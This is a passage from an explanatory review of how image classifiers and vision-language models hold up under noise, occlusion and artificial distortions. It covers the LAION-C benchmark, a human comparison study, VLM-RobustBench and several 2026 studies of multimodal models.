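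A stronger test would be to remove the suspect images from the training set and retrain the model. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) did this for artistic style, training CLIP models on subsets of LAION that contained only natural photographs or only renditions such as drawings. Much of CLIP's usual performance on a style depended on training examples in that style. The same may be true of noise, but the experiment did not remove noisy images.

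Training on web images has not made models immune to noise, even if some of those images contain it. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy fell visibly under ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise from severity 3 (σ = 0.18). Of the 19 corruptions they examined, only Gaussian noise and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across several versions of the model. Exposure during training may therefore explain less of the progress on strong noise than on corruptions such as JPEG compression, which is everywhere on the web.

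### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C applies six distortions that Li and colleagues thought too strange to be common on the web. Each has five levels.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of a grid with another photograph of similar average colour |
| Glitched | Shifts rectangular regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments |
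| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping squares, circles, stars and other figures |
| Stickers | Pastes 16-pixel squares cut from other photographs at random positions |

The images in LAION-C come from ImageNet's validation set. Li and colleagues merged 285 of ImageNet's classes into 16, such as dog, boat and tool, and chose 273 images for each. Applying six distortions at five severity levels each gives 131,040 test images. Li and colleagues evaluated 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two vision-language models from 2024.

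LAION-C ranks models in broadly the same order as ImageNet-C. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66. If there are no ties, the benchmarks agree on which of two models is better for (1 + 0.66)/2 = 83% of pairs. ImageNet-C accuracy is therefore still a fairly good guide to how models handle stranger distortions, even if noise and blur are no longer new to them.

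Stickers and Geometric Shapes are the two distortions that work by covering the object. Li and colleagues measured how much of it they hide.

| Level | Number of shapes | Object hidden by shapes | Number of stickers | Object hidden by stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 61.9% | 100 | 65.8% |
| 2 | 300 | 72.5% | 200 | 76.5% |
| 3 | 600 | 85.4% | 400 | 86.2% |
| 4 | 800 | 90.2% | 600 | 89.5% |
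| 5 | 1,000 | 93.2% | 1,200 | 91.6% |

Even the mildest level hides more than 60% of the object, so LAION-C measures how well models classify mostly hidden objects, not how accuracy falls under light occlusion. The stickers also add misleading content, much like the foreign patches that ConvNeXt handled worse than Swin. When GPT-4o mislabelled these pictures, it typically named something shown on the stickers.

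### Whether the covered pictures can still be classified

A low score would be poor evidence about a model if the distortions had erased all the useful information in the images. To check for this, Li and colleagues took ViT-H, a very large vision transformer pretrained on about two billion LAION images, and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet images with the six distortions applied.

| | Before | After |
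|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Undistorted pictures | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Most of the pictures therefore still contain enough information to identify the class, though Li and colleagues suspect that the strongest Stickers and Mosaic levels may be too hard even after the extra training. Accuracy before that training is uncertain for Geometric Shapes and Stickers, the two distortions that cover parts of the picture, because a separate table of accuracy by level implies different averages, about 12% for Geometric Shapes and 45% for Stickers. Both tables show a large improvement on Geometric Shapes and a clear one on Stickers.

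The information that remains can come from the background rather than the object. If a fish is almost completely hidden, a strip of blue water at the edge of the picture may be enough to choose "fish" from 16 classes. Li and colleagues think the retrained model probably uses such cues, which people would not use, and they don't recommend this training to make models robust. But the experiment supports their argument about ImageNet-C, because it shows how much a model can gain from training on a particular distortion while losing only 0.6 points on undistorted pictures.

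### How the models compare with people

Nineteen students classified distorted pictures in a darkened laboratory. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The students first practised on distortions that did not appear in the main experiment, and they earned a bonus for high accuracy. Each student completed 600 trials, half with one distortion and half with another, for a total of 11,400.

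The table gives average accuracy over the five levels. Chance accuracy is 6.25%. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers, and the ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet.

| | Geometric Shapes | Stickers | Mosaic | Vertical Lines | Glitched | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 40.4% | 35.7% | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| Average person | 34.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% |
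| EVA-G | 81.0% | 53.4% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% |
| EVA02-L | 76.4% | 40.6% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 78.2% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.9% | 38.1% | 34.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 36.5% | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 21.2% | 7.0% | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% |

The best models roughly matched the best person on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched. EVA-G beat the best person by 41 points on Geometric Shapes and 18 on Stickers, two distortions that cover parts of the image. Only about six people saw each distortion, so "best person" means the best of about six, and may be a different person for each distortion. But EVA-G's lead over the average person is even larger, and no plausible choice of participants would close it.

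In a 2018 experiment, people easily beat every network at classifying noisy images, even though they saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. The best models now beat people on LAION-C, although they had not trained on its distortions. The ResNet-50 is still far below people on all six distortions, as its predecessors were on noise, so the reversal comes from newer models rather than an easier test.

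EVA may do well on covered pictures partly because it was trained to reconstruct hidden parts of about 30 million pictures, which Li and colleagues suggest helps models cope with covered objects. If so, EVA had already learned to work from scattered visible pieces, even though the stickers and shapes are new to it. Whether a test is out of distribution then depends on the model's training task as well as its training pictures.

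The background may explain some of the rest. Some vision transformers still classified images correctly when hardly any of the object was visible, which Li and colleagues attribute to subtle cues in the remaining background. Such cues would not help much when every object has the same background, as in a warehouse where they all lie on the same shelf.

Models and people also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

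κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of pictures that a model and a person both get right or both get wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means no more overlap than chance. The measured values stayed below about 0.45.

However, κ can't reach 1 when the model and people differ in accuracy. EVA-G averages 67.5% across the benchmark and people average 47.0%, so chance agreement is 0.675 × 0.470 + 0.325 × 0.530 = 49%. They can agree on at most 79.5% of the pictures, because their accuracies differ by 20.5 percentage points. The highest possible κ is therefore (0.795 − 0.490)/(1 − 0.490), or about 0.6. The measured values are below this maximum, which is consistent with the models using different cues from people, but the gap is smaller than it would be if the maximum were 1.

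### Questions about damaged pictures

Vision-language models are usually tested with questions about a picture instead of a list of classes. A model can often answer without seeing the picture, as when the question is which planet is largest and the picture shows Jupiter. As noise or occlusion increases, accuracy should therefore fall toward the model's accuracy without a picture, which can be far above chance.

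Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) measured this floor in *VLM-RobustBench* for 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They used 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has university-level questions with up to ten options. For the nine models in their main comparison, the picture added an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A loss of 6 points would therefore remove about half of the picture's contribution on MMMU-Pro, compared with about 13% on MMBench.

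Their benchmark has 42 graded corruptions at low, medium and high strength and seven that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down. They found that nominal severity poorly predicts difficulty. On MMBench, the mildest glass blur lowered the models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while the strongest darkening lowered them by 1.6. Enlarging the picture sixfold by interpolation lowered scores by up to 34 points.

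Even within a single corruption, a stronger level did less harm than a weaker one in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. These percentages probably overstate the problem, because many of the corruptions hardly affect accuracy, so one or two questions can reverse the order of two levels (one question is worth 0.19 points on MMMU-Pro). The reversal is clearer for glass blur, which does steadily less harm as its level rises. The level sets the width of the blur, and a wider blur may smooth over the displaced pixels that cause the harm.

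Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models tolerate noise and compression well but are sensitive to changes in spatial structure. For Gaussian noise, this conclusion applies only to low strengths. They tested σ = 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10, and their "high" level, 0.10, lies between the first two levels of ImageNet-C. At these levels, Gaussian noise was not among the five most harmful corruptions for any model, and the lowest level raised average accuracy on MMBench by a fraction of a point.

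Their results for shot noise are a better guide to strong noise. The usual formula gives shot noise a standard deviation of √(y/k) at a point with brightness y, where k is the strength setting. The table lists the standard deviation for each of the three settings at medium brightness (y = 0.5), along with the loss on MMBench in percentage points.

| Level | k | Standard deviation | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 |
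|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 | 0.14 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| High | 5 | 0.32 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |

At medium brightness, the weakest shot noise is stronger than the strongest Gaussian noise. Accuracy losses rise steadily with noise strength and differ by more than a factor of two between model families.

The benchmark occludes the centre of the picture, a random area or a grid of cells. On MMBench, the strongest central block lowered scores by 5.7 to 9.0 points in the models for which it was among the five worst corruptions. It lowered Gemma 3's score on MMMU-Pro by only 5.6 points, but that was about half of the 10.8 points the picture had added. The strongest random block hides 25% of the picture, much less than LAION-C hides.

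Longer reasoning did not make up for the damage. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons at length before answering lost an average of 3.8 points on MMMU-Pro over all 133 conditions, while the ordinary version lost about 0.5. The reasoning version was also far more accurate on clean pictures (50.0% against 35.2%). A model that uses more of the information in a picture can lose more accuracy when the picture is damaged.

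### Stronger noise and the detail a question needs

*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with severity 5 noise, applying one of several noise types to each picture. The table compares two of the paper's baseline models, LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Questions | LLaVA-1.5, clean | LLaVA-1.5, noise | Qwen2.5-VL, clean | Qwen2.5-VL, noise |
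|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes (VQAv2) | 76.7 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 58.8 |
| Objects and their relations (GQA) | 61.9 | 57.4 | 60.2 | 47.3 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 46.1 | 35.0 | 81.8 | 34.1 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 18.1 | 13.2 | 83.0 | 23.4 |
| University subjects (MMMU) | 36.1 | 35.5 | 50.4 | 45.5 |

Qwen2.5-VL lost 48 points on text and 60 on charts but only 5 on university subjects. Letters and thin lines disappear in noise that leaves large shapes visible, and a model can answer many of the university questions from general knowledge.

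More surprisingly, the newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, fell below LLaVA-1.5 on the first three sets of questions. A likely reason is that LLaVA-1.5 first shrinks each picture to 336 pixels, which averages away part of the noise, while Qwen2.5-VL works at close to the original size. The higher resolution helps Qwen2.5-VL read clean text but also preserves more of the noise. Parikh and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the models differ in many other ways.

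During training, their own method, latent denoising, adds Gaussian noise to about 10% of the features the model computes from a picture, masks another 2%, and teaches the model to recover the originals. The trained model needs no extra computation to run. On GQA, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 60.2 to 64.6 on clean pictures and from 47.3 to 53.7 under noise, so much of the gain under noise came from the model's better performance on clean pictures. On TextVQA nearly all of it did, with gains of 1.9 points on clean pictures and 2.4 under noise. Those gains are small compared with the 48 points by which noise had lowered the score.

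Noise also affects larger commercial models. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that combine text, pictures or video, and sound on 273 questions. At the strongest of four noise levels, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 73.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 78.4% to 62.8%. The six commercial models lost 11.6 points on average and the eight others 11.3, so higher accuracy on clean inputs did not make models more tolerant of noise. On average, noise was the most harmful of the seven visual corruptions. The models still had undamaged text and sound, which probably reduced the losses.

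In the same study, the strongest level of occlusion lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by only 1.3 points. But human checkers had removed 83% of the pictures at that level because they could no longer interpret them, and the rest were probably the easiest. Kang and colleagues therefore treat the drop as a lower bound. Unlike this study, LAION-C keeps pictures that people can't recognise and gives models credit for recognising them.

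The most complete curve for Gaussian noise alone comes from a language model adapted to take images. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected GLM-5.3, a large language model built for text only, to an existing image network by training a small adapter between them, leaving both large networks unchanged. The combined model scored 62.9% on MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions with pictures and 41.9% without.

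| σ | Accuracy, all 1,730 questions | Accuracy, 180 selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.9% | 61.1% |
| 0.02 | 64.6% | not tested |
| 0.05 | 64.7% | not tested |
| 0.10 | 63.2% | 61.1% |
| 0.25 | not tested | 55.6% |
| 0.50 | not tested | 51.7% |
| 1.00 | not tested | 41.7% |

Accuracy on the exam questions shows no clear loss up to σ = 0.10, a noise level at which a standard ResNet-50 mislabels about half of ImageNet's pictures. At σ = 0.50, beyond the strongest noise in ImageNet-C, roughly half of the benefit of seeing the picture remains. The tasks are too different to compare directly, since exam questions often use large diagrams, while a ResNet-50 has to distinguish dog breeds.

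The losses at the middle noise levels are imprecise because they are based on only 180 questions. The 95% interval for the loss at σ = 0.25 runs from 0.6 to 10.6 points. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the σ = 1.00 test on the other 1,550 questions, where accuracy fell from 62.7% to 41.3%, almost exactly the score without pictures, so the pictures no longer helped the model at that noise level.
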